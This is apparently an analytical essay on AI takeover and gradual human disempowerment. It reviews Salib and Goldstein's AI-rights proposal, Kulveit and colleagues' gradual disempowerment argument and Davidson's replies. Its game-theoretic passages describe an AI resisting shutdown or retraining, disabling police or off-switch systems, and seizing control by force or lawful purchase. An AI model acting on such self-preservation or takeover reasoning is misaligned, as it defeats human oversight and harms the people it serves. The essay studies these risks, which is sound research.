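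An AI could also stop needing human experts long before it stopped needing manual workers. Rodriguez reports Kokotajlo's suggestion that superintelligences might, as an intermediate step, coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones. A strike by a few hundred power engineers could stop an AI that relied on them, but if the AI could coach almost anyone to do their work, it would only have to find a few hundred other people willing to do it for pay.

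An AI that depends on people might still take over. If it needs a chip factory, it doesn't need the factory's present owners or the government that taxes it. It might seize control of all three and keep the staff at work. Its need for people would protect their lives, and perhaps their wages, but not their say in how anything was run.

### How long each reason would last

An AI would stop needing human supply chains one part at a time. It could probably do without accountants and programmers while it still depended on miners, electricians and the makers of chip-making machines. As long as it needed people for any part of the chain, it would have reason to protect much of the society around them. A chip factory needs clean water, dozens of chemicals and staff who can get to work and buy food, so a collapsing state could ruin the AI's plans even if the factory itself were undamaged. The AI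 would no longer have this reason to protect society once it became self-sufficient.

An AI that could do a job itself might still buy from human firms if they could do it more cheaply. The firms most likely to keep its business would be those whose work took fewer resources when done by people than by machines, and there would probably be fewer of them each year. Some firms might survive by replacing their staff with AIs, and the AI would buy from them just as readily. Markets could therefore continue long after human employment ended, with AIs as both buyers and sellers and people, if they were fortunate, as shareholders.

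Even people who produced nothing could be protected from theft if an AI wanted to avoid the damage of a conflict or keep a good reputation. This protection would weaken as the AI's defences improved, unless other AIs of similar strength were willing to punish the theft. A reputation would be of no use to a single AI with no equals.

Grace's simplest trade, in which an AI pays people to get out of the way, might last longest because it requires no skill from them. But an AI would never pay people more to leave than it would lose by removing them. If clearing a town by force would cost it a million dollars, the townspeople could hope for almost a million between them. If better machines cut the cost to a hundred dollars, they would get less than a hundred.

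## A proposal to give AI systems property and contract rights

Most of the trades in the last section were safe for people only if something made the AI respect their property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that the law should also make people respect an AI's property. Peter Salib teaches law at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein teaches philosophy at the University of Hong Kong. They want AIs that can carry out their own long-term plans to be able to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who wrongfully damages them or their property. Companies, which are also non-human agents whose goals may differ from ours, already have these rights. Salib and Goldstein support the proposal because they think it would make people safer, and they don't claim that AIs deserve the rights.

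The proposal applies to AIs that have goals at least partly in conflict with ours, can predict how others will react, and have moderate power. An AI of moderate power could do people enormous harm but might lose a war against them. People can reliably switch off a weaker AI, and a much stronger one could defeat humanity without risk.

### Why each side would attack

Under current law, an AI is its maker's property. Suppose the theorem-prover belongs to a company that wanted a general research assistant. The company owns all of the AI's working time, so every hour the AI spends on unwanted theorems is a loss. The company would do better to switch it off and run a replacement with goals closer to the company's. The AI can't prove theorems once it is off, so it has a reason to resist. If it does, the police and perhaps the army will side with the company, which gives the AI a reason to disable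 them too. Replacing the AI would therefore benefit only the company while exposing everyone to the risk of retaliation.

Salib and Goldstein treat this as a game between two players, people and AIs, each of whom can attack the other or ignore it. To attack is to try to disempower the other side for good, because a half-measure would invite a counterattack. For people, that includes switching the AI off or retraining it. Salib and Goldstein's 2025 draft of *AI Rights for Human Safety* gives the following payoffs, with the AI's first in each pair:

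| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore the AI's dominant strategy, because it does better that way whatever people do. The payoffs are symmetrical, so attacking is people's dominant strategy too. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they ignored one another.

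Only the order of the payoffs matters. It reflects the assumptions that a winner can use the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of what both sides want, and that attacking is better than only defending. If a surprise attack did so much damage that it was worth only 2,500 to the attacker, neither side would want to attack a peaceful neighbour, and peace could last as long as each trusted the other. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

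### Rights that would not be enough

Salib and Goldstein think that making it a crime for an AI to harm people would fail as a deterrent, because an AI that already expects people to switch it off has nothing more to lose.

Another possibility is a right not to be deleted or retrained, like the rights proposed by people who worry that AIs may suffer. The company could still make the AI work for it all day, but would have to treat it less badly. In the draft, an obedient AI gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. This keeps the peace because the AI would get only 1,000 from a war, and people would get only 3,000 by leaving the AI alone.

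This peace is fragile. Suppose people could get only 3,999 instead of 5,000 from an AI that didn't fight back. They would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, leaving them less than 2,999. They would do better to leave the AI alone and get 3,000, but the AI would then do best by attacking them. Even with the original numbers, people would be in more danger if they became kinder and stopped exploiting the AI.

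The AI would also have reason to doubt that people would keep their promise, since keeping it would make them poorer. If they expected the AI to grow stronger, they would be tempted to break the promise while they could still win a conflict.

Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve their own abilities, because an AI could use these rights to become stronger quickly or in secret. They take no firm view on whether AIs should vote. They don't think an AI would need political rights to benefit from property and contract rights, since foreign companies can enforce contracts in American courts without being able to vote.

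### How small contracts change the payoffs

People and AIs can't escape the dilemma by signing a peace treaty, because if an AI destroyed humanity, no court would be left to enforce it. But a court can enforce a small contract, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time.

Without a court, each side would be tempted to cheat. In the draft's example, both get 3 if they keep the bargain and 1 if neither does. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If a court makes the cheater pay compensation and costs, cheating is worth only 2, so both sides keep the bargain and get 3.

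A gain of 3 per bargain is tiny compared with the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack, but the two sides can make a new bargain every day, while one can conquer the other only once. After 1,667 bargains, each side has earned 5,001. The right to make contracts also makes both sides richer, so people have less reason to take it away than a right that costs them money.

War is still possible. If the AI expects people to attack tomorrow, future bargains are worth nothing to it, and it should attack today. When lasting peace is worth 6,000 to each side, the AI does better by keeping the peace only if it thinks people are more than 50 per cent likely to keep it too. When peace is worth 10,000, a chance above one in six is enough. This is why Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous. People could still force such AIs to work for nothing, so choosing to pay them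 would be good evidence that people meant to keep the peace.

The sum depends on how much the AI values later bargains. According to a footnote in the draft, if the players cared less about the future, cooperation would generally need more bargains to be the better choice. This is true only if they care very slightly less. If each bargain is worth 0.1 per cent less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. The AI could discount later bargains this much because it is impatient, or because there is a one-in-a-thousand chance after each bargain that it would find a machine to replace its human partners.

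A known end date would be worse. Suppose both sides knew that AIs would have no use for people after 2050. Each would plan to attack just before then, so each would want to attack slightly earlier than the other, and repeating this reasoning would lead both to want to attack now. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation in their model depends on there being no fixed last round. Nobody is likely to know the exact date, but the more accurately both sides could predict it, the less stable peace would be.

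The figure of 5,000 also has to include everything a winner could ever do with the loser's resources. For the theorem-prover, those uses could be worth far more than 1,667 bargains.

### What an AI would want from the law

In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, an AI wants only to discover prime numbers. It hires people to maintain its computers so that it can spend its own time on primes, and it might pay them with the formula for a vaccine. It needs a court to make its employees do the work they agreed to and to stop anyone from confiscating what it earns. So although it doesn't care about the vaccine, the people or the law, it has an instrumental interest in the survival of courts, banks and property registers.

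An AI with property also has something to lose, because a court could fine it or ban it from a trade, as courts do with people and companies. Salib and Goldstein therefore think legal duties for AIs could work only after AIs had rights. They contrast this with a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to train AIs to want to follow the law. An AI that wanted this for its own sake would keep obeying a court it no longer needed, whereas the prime-number AI would stop once disobeying served its goal better. Developers could try to give an AI both motives, but making it want to follow the law requires them to get its final goals right, while deterring it with penalties does not.

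The AI would be interested in some institutions and not others. A court that heard its claims against suppliers would be useful to it, but a family court or a school board might not be. An elected parliament could be a threat, since a new government might tax away the AI's earnings. Salib and Goldstein reply that few governments tax foreign companies so heavily, because they would lose the benefits of doing business with those companies. That is a good reason for a government to keep taxes moderate, but an AI might prefer not to depend on the government acting sensibly.

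There is some evidence that trade makes groups of people less likely to fight. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded with each other in the past. In an experiment in Israel, people given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But trade may also change what people know or feel about their neighbours, and an AI with a fixed final goal might not change in that way. Neither study involved one group that was vastly more capable than the other.

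One of their historical examples, the Portuguese Inquisition, is less encouraging. The Inquisition imprisoned wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took their property. Foreigners who had lent money to these merchants couldn't recover it and became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. Salib and Goldstein use the case to show that contracts are of little use to people whom others may freely rob or destroy. The case also shows that a powerful institution may continue to damage profitable trade when it has other goals or can keep what it seizes.

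### Enforcing a contract against a stronger party

An AI that kept its money in a bank would have to pay its debts, because a court could order the bank to hand the money over. An AI with its own power stations, factories and robots could ignore the court. Salib and Goldstein think an AI would obey the law as long as it expected to gain more from peace than from war. They don't claim that law could restrain every AI, however powerful.

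They give an example in which war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 40 per cent of the total to each side, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than that. Suppose the AI becomes much stronger and its chance of winning rises to 90 per cent. War is now worth 72 per cent to the AI and 8 per cent to people. Both would still prefer some divisions to war, but only ones that give the AI more than 72 per cent. If people legally own half of everything, the AI gets 50 per cent by respecting their property, so it would fight unless future trade was worth at least another 22 per cent.

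People could keep the peace by giving the AI more property as it grew stronger, but a legal right to property is supposed to protect its owner from that sort of demand.

Salib and Goldstein suggest two ways to stop the gap from becoming so wide. One is to attach duties to an AI's rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence, and could require them to record what they used their computers for. Penalties would depend on how far an offence helped the AI become ungovernable, since an AI that secretly made itself better at designing chips might not yet have harmed anyone. These duties would help only if people could detect and punish offences, which would become harder as the AI became more capable. Strict limits would also reduce what the AI gained from peace.

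The other is to make war more damaging to the AI. Even an unreliable off switch would add to its risk. People could also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over, which would probably hurt the AI much more than it hurt them. In the example, if war destroyed half of everything the AI wanted, a 90 per cent chance of winning would be worth only 45 per cent of the original total, less than the 50 per cent it could have lawfully. The AI would therefore have a strong reason to disable the system first or to stockpile a large number of chips.

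Salib and Goldstein think that whether people would still be worth trading with depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of chips, people can do work that its computers would otherwise have to do, and it can give them energy in return. If it is short of energy, it would do better to take the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would solve the problem by building fusion reactors. But an AI that always wants to find more prime numbers might use the extra energy to run more computers until it was short of energy again. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI strong enough to win a conflict with people while losing almost nothing would eventually have no reason to keep the peace.

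### Whether AIs would keep human law

AIs might still need contracts with each other after they no longer need contracts with people. Salib and Goldstein expect formal law to matter more as an economy becomes larger and more complex. They compare this with the legal scholar Robert Ellickson's finding that people in small, close communities settle many disputes through custom and reputation.

It isn't clear which of these cases AIs would resemble. A billion AIs trading at high speed would be a very large economy. But if they could inspect each other's goals and remember every past deal, they might need courts as little as Ellickson's neighbours did. Copies of a single AI might not need contracts, because they would all have the same goals.

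The Maghribi traders, eleventh-century Jewish merchants around the Mediterranean, enforced many of their agreements themselves. They hired each other as agents in distant ports, and if an agent cheated one of them, the others refused to employ him. The arrangement worked well for members but did little for outsiders. AIs could have a similar arrangement among themselves, with people as the outsiders.

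AIs might keep human law because it already exists and everyone knows what to expect from it. Changing it could also make AIs worry about losing their own property next, unless the change affected only the protections for people. Similarly, human law today has detailed rules for enforcing contracts between people and companies but treats AIs as property, and few owners of houses or shares feel less secure because of it.

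Giving AIs and people the same rights under the same statutes might make it harder to weaken people's rights without also weakening those of AIs. For example, a judge who refused to enforce a person's contract would weaken a precedent that AIs also relied on. This protection would last only until someone amended the statutes, so a great deal would depend on who controlled the legislature.

### Gaining control by lawful purchase

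AIs might gain control without breaking any laws. Suppose they own 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 20 per cent a year while people's grows by 5 per cent. After about 35 years, the AIs would own half of all wealth, and after 50 years nearly nine tenths. People might not object, because by the 35th year they would be more than five times as rich as they were at the start.

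Salib and Goldstein consider the danger that an AI would use its rights to grow until it could defeat humanity easily, and would then attack. They answer that without rights, an AI of moderate power would attack much sooner, so rights would at worst delay the war. But people might win the earlier war. If they had a 60 per cent chance of winning it, and the AI were certain to win a later one, granting it rights would improve people's chances only if the peace were more than 60 per cent likely to last. Salib and Goldstein expect rights to do more good than harm, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate these probabilities.

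The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Guardian that granting AIs rights would be a huge mistake, because people would then not be allowed to shut AIs down. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights*, an essay updated in January 2026, replies that human rights law has always balanced some people's rights against those of others, and that neither group has to give up its rights entirely.

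Salib and Goldstein think people would quickly override AIs' rights if an AI tried to take over and failed. That seems likely after such a frightening event. But an AI that only grew richer every year would never give people such a clear reason to act. Its customers, employees and investors would have good reasons to oppose a shutdown.

Barnett (2024), in a forum post with the same title as Salib and Goldstein's paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, wrote that the paper matched many of his own thoughts about governing AI. Some supporters of AI rights object strongly to AIs seizing power suddenly by violence or crime, but much less to their gaining it gradually through legal rights and voluntary trade. On this view, an AI that earned most of the world's wealth would have wronged people no more than a successful company does. Others compare humanity to the founder of a small firm, who may do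 better with a minority share in a much larger one than by insisting on staying in charge.

Critics reply that a series of lawful purchases could still ruin people. AIs might buy farmland and cover it with computers until millions could no longer afford food. Every seller would have agreed to the price, and many would be rich, but the tenants who worked the land and the people in cities who ate what it grew would have had no say in the sales.

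A government could prevent this by taxing the AIs or protecting farmland, as long as it could still pass laws that its largest taxpayers opposed. Salib and Goldstein's ban on buying political influence would help, but an AI that owned most of a country's factories could still influence a vote by announcing where it planned to build the next one. If the government gave way, its courts could go on working as before. They would enforce the AIs' title to the farmland, and the police would remove anyone who tried to plant crops on it.

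## How human institutions could be replaced without any AI wanting to replace them

The AIs in the farmland example had their own uses for the land. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if AIs had no plans of their own and did whatever their owners asked. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run them. Firms and governments may replace people with AIs in one job after another because the AIs are cheaper or better. Each replacement would make institutions less dependent on people, which would weaken one of their reasons to serve them.

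People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott, but also just by being needed. A government that wants a productive economy has to keep its workers healthy and teach them to read, even if none of them can vote. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

### What institutions need people for

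In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. Firms therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. Suppose a coffee company replaces its managers with AIs that do the same work for a tenth of the price. Its competitors have to do the same or lose customers. A new manager needs years of training, but firms can copy a trained AI in minutes and pay no social security contributions for it. Students stop preparing for jobs they expect to disappear, so even companies that would prefer people soon have fewer to hire. As wages fall, people buy less coffee, and more of the economy serves customers who still have money, many of them firms that run AIs.

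Culture has depended on people to repeat its ideas, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. If AIs wrote, recommended and read most of the world's books and posts, they could keep such an ideology going whatever happened to its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a fairly harmless early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers reported them, so Sydney entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies then took on the character with very little prompting.

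States need people to pay taxes, work in offices, and serve in the army and the police. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why rulers agreed to share power, and finds that these needs were a large part of the reason. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars, when governments wanted willing soldiers and more tax. Public schools became more attractive to those in power because industry needed educated workers. Von Knebel is less convinced that rulers gave way because they feared an armed population, since countries where more people own guns are not noticeably more democratic.

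Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. A government with automated police and weapons would have less need to worry about that, and its surveillance might stop a protest before it began.

People could live well on dividends or public payments while having less and less say, which is close to what Bales calls disenfranchisement. In a worse outcome, many people can't afford food, as in the farmland example, even though the economy is booming.

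### A state that stops living on wages

Suppose a country taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent. Over twenty years, AIs take over most of the work. Wages fall by more than half, but profits grow to six times their old level because AI-run firms produce so much.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 500 | 200 |
| Profits | 300 | 1,800 |
| Tax on wages | 150 | 60 |
| Tax on profits | 60 | 360 |
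| Total revenue | 210 | 420 |

The government has twice as much money as before, but the share from wages has dropped from 71 to 14 per cent.

This changes which policies pay for themselves. Suppose that spending 12 units on schools and clinics raises wages by 10 per cent. Before, that added 50 units to wages and 15 to tax revenue, so the government gained 3. Now it adds only 20 to wages and 6 to tax revenue, so the government loses 6. Spending the same 12 units on power lines for data centres raises profits by 5 per cent and tax revenue by 18 units, so the government gains 6. A finance minister who cared only about the budget would therefore switch from building schools to building power lines.

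Protest also becomes much less effective. A month-long general strike used to stop almost everything and cost the government 17.5 units, a twelfth of its yearly revenue. Now the AI-run firms keep working during a strike, so it costs the government only 5 units, just over 1 per cent of revenue. If firms that make a tenth of all profits threaten to move abroad, the government could lose 36 units, as much as it collects in tax on 60 per cent of all wages.

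The government could share out its new wealth. People used to take home 350 units after tax and now take home 140. The government could pay them another 210 and still have 210 left for public services, as much as it had before. Nobody would be poorer, but people used to pay the government 150 units a year, and they would now receive 150 more than they pay. If the government stopped the payments, they would lose 60 per cent of their income. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting a burden. The payments would make up for people's weaker position in the economy, but people would depend much more on the government continuing to treat them well.

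This country's government might well still pay for schools. Voters can still demand them, and they are easier to afford now that 12 units is under 3 per cent of the budget instead of nearly 6. But elections would be the only pressure on the government to pay for them, whereas economic need used to be a second.

### The evidence from oil states

Some countries already live on money that doesn't come from their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. In a 1970 study of Iran, the economist Hossein Mahdavy pointed out that a government with enough oil income can grow without taxing its citizens and use the money to buy off or suppress its opponents. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect.

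The historical evidence for this is mixed. Smith and Waldner review several decades of research on whether oil harms democracy in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. Most published studies find that it does, but they measure oil wealth and democracy in different ways, so their results are less comparable than they seem. Very few can separate the effects of oil from the effects of whatever else made a country depend on it. There are also clear exceptions. The United States and Canada stayed democratic as oil and other resources helped make them rich, oil money arguably supported democracy in Venezuela for decades, and Mexico and Indonesia became democracies while they were major producers.

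Smith and Waldner conclude that any resource curse is mostly limited to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there the comparison may mislead. Oil may have helped tiny monarchies survive as separate countries while larger neighbours absorbed similar ones without oil. If so, a list of today's countries includes only the survivors, and oil will seem to have produced monarchies that it only preserved.

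Other researchers still find a strong effect since about 1980, after governments in developing countries had taken over oil income that used to go to foreign companies. Countries have also tended to become more democratic after their oil production peaked. Both findings fit the idea that the source of a government's money matters. Overall, the research gives some support to the claim that oil money helps autocrats stay in power, but much less to the claim that it turns established democracies into dictatorships.

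An AI-funded state could still be worse than an oil state, because oil replaces only the taxpayers, while AI could also replace the soldiers. The Shah of Iran had plenty of oil money in 1979, but he fell when his army declared itself neutral, which an army of robots might not have done.

AI-funded states could be freer than oil-funded ones because a company can build its next data centre in another country, while an oil field can't move. Von Knebel discusses the theory that rich people resist democracy less when they can move their wealth abroad, since voters then can't tax them very heavily. But the same mobility would make AI profits harder to tax. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) predicts that tax revenue will fall as income moves from labour to capital and AI accountants make everyone's tax affairs more complicated. If firms in the example bargained their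 tax rate down to 5 per cent, the government would collect only 150 units, less than it did when the economy was two-fifths of the size.

### Replacement without an AI that wants it

AIs could replace human institutions without wanting to, though people who expect AIs to leave those institutions alone usually assume otherwise. In the tax example, the firms wanted to cut costs, the ministers wanted revenue and the customers wanted cheaper coffee, but no AI wanted anything from the government. The result would have been much the same if the AIs had been as indifferent as the theorem-prover or had valued parliaments for their own sake, as long as they did the work their owners gave them.

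Something similar has happened on a small scale. Cities used to control taxis through public commissions, which licensed drivers and set fares. Ride-hailing apps let passengers find a car and rate the driver directly. The companies behind the apps wanted the taxi business, but most passengers used them only to get home. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, taxis' share of trips in places such as New York fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years, and private companies took over much of the commissions' role.

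Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in the economy, culture and the state to speed each other up. A firm that grows rich by using AIs can spend more on lobbying and advertising. Laws and public opinion then become more favourable to AI, and the firm automates more jobs. Governments that hesitate also risk falling behind foreign rivals. If two countries start out equal, and one grows by 6 per cent a year while the other protects human jobs and grows by 2 per cent, the first will be almost four times as large after 35 years. The most powerful countries could then be those where ordinary people have least influence.

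Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, asks why the influence wouldn't run the other way. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well now, so each might help keep the others that way. For example, governments break up monopolies, and public anger changes laws. The original paper replies that a link between two institutions works equally well in either direction. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to weaken the laws and change the attitudes that threatened them. The outcome probably depends on whether people secure their political power before they lose their economic power.

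### Whether AIs would warn their owners

Davidson's main objection is about aligned AIs, which do what their developers and users want. He thinks the few people who lead the most powerful governments and AI companies could ask truthful AIs where their policies were heading. If they learned that they would lose everything, they would have every reason to agree to stop. He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite aligned AIs are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AIs.

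Much depends on whom the AIs serve. Kulveit wrote in a reply under Davidson's post that he expected a government's AIs to serve the government as an institution, not the people who lead it. A president might ask such an AI how to regain control of the civil service and learn that most ways of doing so are illegal. If the AIs served the president personally, the country would be on its way to a dictatorship, and many people would resist.

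People also tend to check advice less once it has usually been right. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concludes that a system that can only talk gains control as its user stops questioning it, and that its own answers affect how quickly this happens. A safety test at launch could miss this even if it confirmed that no single answer could do much harm. If a minister checks every recommendation in the first year but only one in fifty by the third, the AI is then deciding 98 per cent of the cases, even though its role is still only to give advice.

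Even a perfect warning might not be enough. An AI could truthfully tell a factory owner both that automation was weakening everyone's influence and that the factory would go bankrupt without it. Davidson thinks that a few large companies and governments, dealing with each other repeatedly and with help from AIs, could probably reach an agreement. But he says this could fail because a government might need to inspect the data and code that went into another country's AI before trusting it, and neither country might be willing to be inspected first.

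He also doubts that handing over decisions is always bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might govern better on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state run by AIs could have less crime and better services, but they worry about what people could do if the state later stopped serving them.

### Whether owners and voters would keep control

Davidson also points out that when wages disappear, the income goes to the owners of firms, who by default are people. If AIs earned wages, competition between copies would push those wages down to roughly the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything left over. He therefore expects a few people to become extremely powerful, which he considers a serious danger, but he doesn't expect everyone to lose power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes companies for AI agents, accepts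 that such companies might come to control much of the economy, but argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

Kulveit answers that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has almost no say in what it collects or how the money is spent. A reader objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne. If human owners resisted as hard, the result would look more like an ordinary AI takeover than a gradual one. This is a good objection, but kings had more obvious reasons to fight. The owner of an AI firm might get richer every time she delegated another decision, and never reach a point where resisting seemed worthwhile.

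Owners wouldn't necessarily gain whatever control voters lost. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that governments, firms and citizens can all lose control at the same time. It cites a finding that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. A fault in one company's models could affect thousands of firms at once, and none of them would gain from it. If owners did keep control, everyone else would depend on how much the owners cared about them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes this as the alignment problem moving from the machines to the people in charge of them.

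Davidson suggests giving every citizen a share of the money from AI taxes, and requiring them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new government decision every year. In the tax example, if investments returned 5 per cent, they would have to total 4,200 units to pay out 210 a year. That is ten years of the government's entire revenue, so the government would have to start saving early.

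Alaska does something similar with its oil money, paying every resident a yearly dividend from a public fund. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half because the state was short of money, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. Voters were angry, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised to restore the dividend. It was less secure than many Alaskans had thought, but they could still vote against the people who had cut it.

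### Whether institutions would adapt as they did before

Earlier machines took over weaving, laundry and arithmetic, and most people eventually found other work. Governments introduced public schools, factory laws and pensions during the same period. Davidson thinks gradual change gives people time to see what is going wrong and to respond with much better technology than they have now. He suggests most of the work on the problem could wait until then.

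Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines each took over a narrow task and left people to do something harder. A calculator does the sum, but someone has to decide which sum to do, and an AI may be able to decide that as well. Waiting could also be risky, because most workers' pay could still be rising shortly before it collapses. In a simplified model they present, wages rise for a while as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

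New York's taxi commission did recover some of its influence. In 2018 the city stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars, and the commission then set a minimum rate of pay for their drivers. The city had this leverage because it could withhold the streets and licences that the cars needed. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* predicts that such leverage will last only while the expense it can impose is large compared with what the stronger party can produce.

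Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet argue in *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) that democracies should redesign their institutions now. They would treat some AI systems as a fourth centre of power alongside people, the state and businesses, and use checks and balances so that each limits the others. Their plan assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, so it offers little to people elsewhere. It also needs a state strong enough to enforce the limits. Kulveit and colleagues also support several limits, including human oversight of important decisions and taxes on AI revenue to pay for human participation. But they expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the more a rule costs a company, the harder the company will try to get round it. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

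### Which observations would tell the two sides apart

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track labour's share of national output, the share of major business decisions that AIs make, and how complicated laws are becoming. These figures would show how far automation had gone, but most of them wouldn't settle the dispute with Davidson, who also expects wages to disappear and AIs to make nearly all decisions but thinks those decisions could still be good for people.

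Public spending would be a better test. Researchers could look for countries where taxes on wages have fallen quickly as a share of revenue but voters still want the same services. If governments kept paying for schools and clinics that no longer paid for themselves, that would support Davidson's view. If governments cut these services while total revenue was rising, that would support Kulveit's. Researchers would have to allow for other causes, such as an ageing population that needs fewer schools, and would need more than a few years of data.

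The argument about advice is easier to test because leaders already use AIs. Someone could record how companies respond when an AI gives them a clear warning that would be expensive to follow. If companies usually act on such warnings, or agree with competitors to slow down together, Davidson is right that truthful AIs can help people coordinate. If they switch to an AI that tells them what they want to hear, he is probably too optimistic.

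Institutions could also check whether they can still overrule their AIs. A tax office could do a sample of its work without AI for one week every year, and a company's shareholders could vote for a policy that its AI managers had advised against. If the tax office did about as well each year, and the company did what its shareholders voted for, people would still have real control. If the office needed a month in the third year for work that took a week in the first, its staff would be losing the ability to take the work back, even if all the AIs' tax bills were correct.
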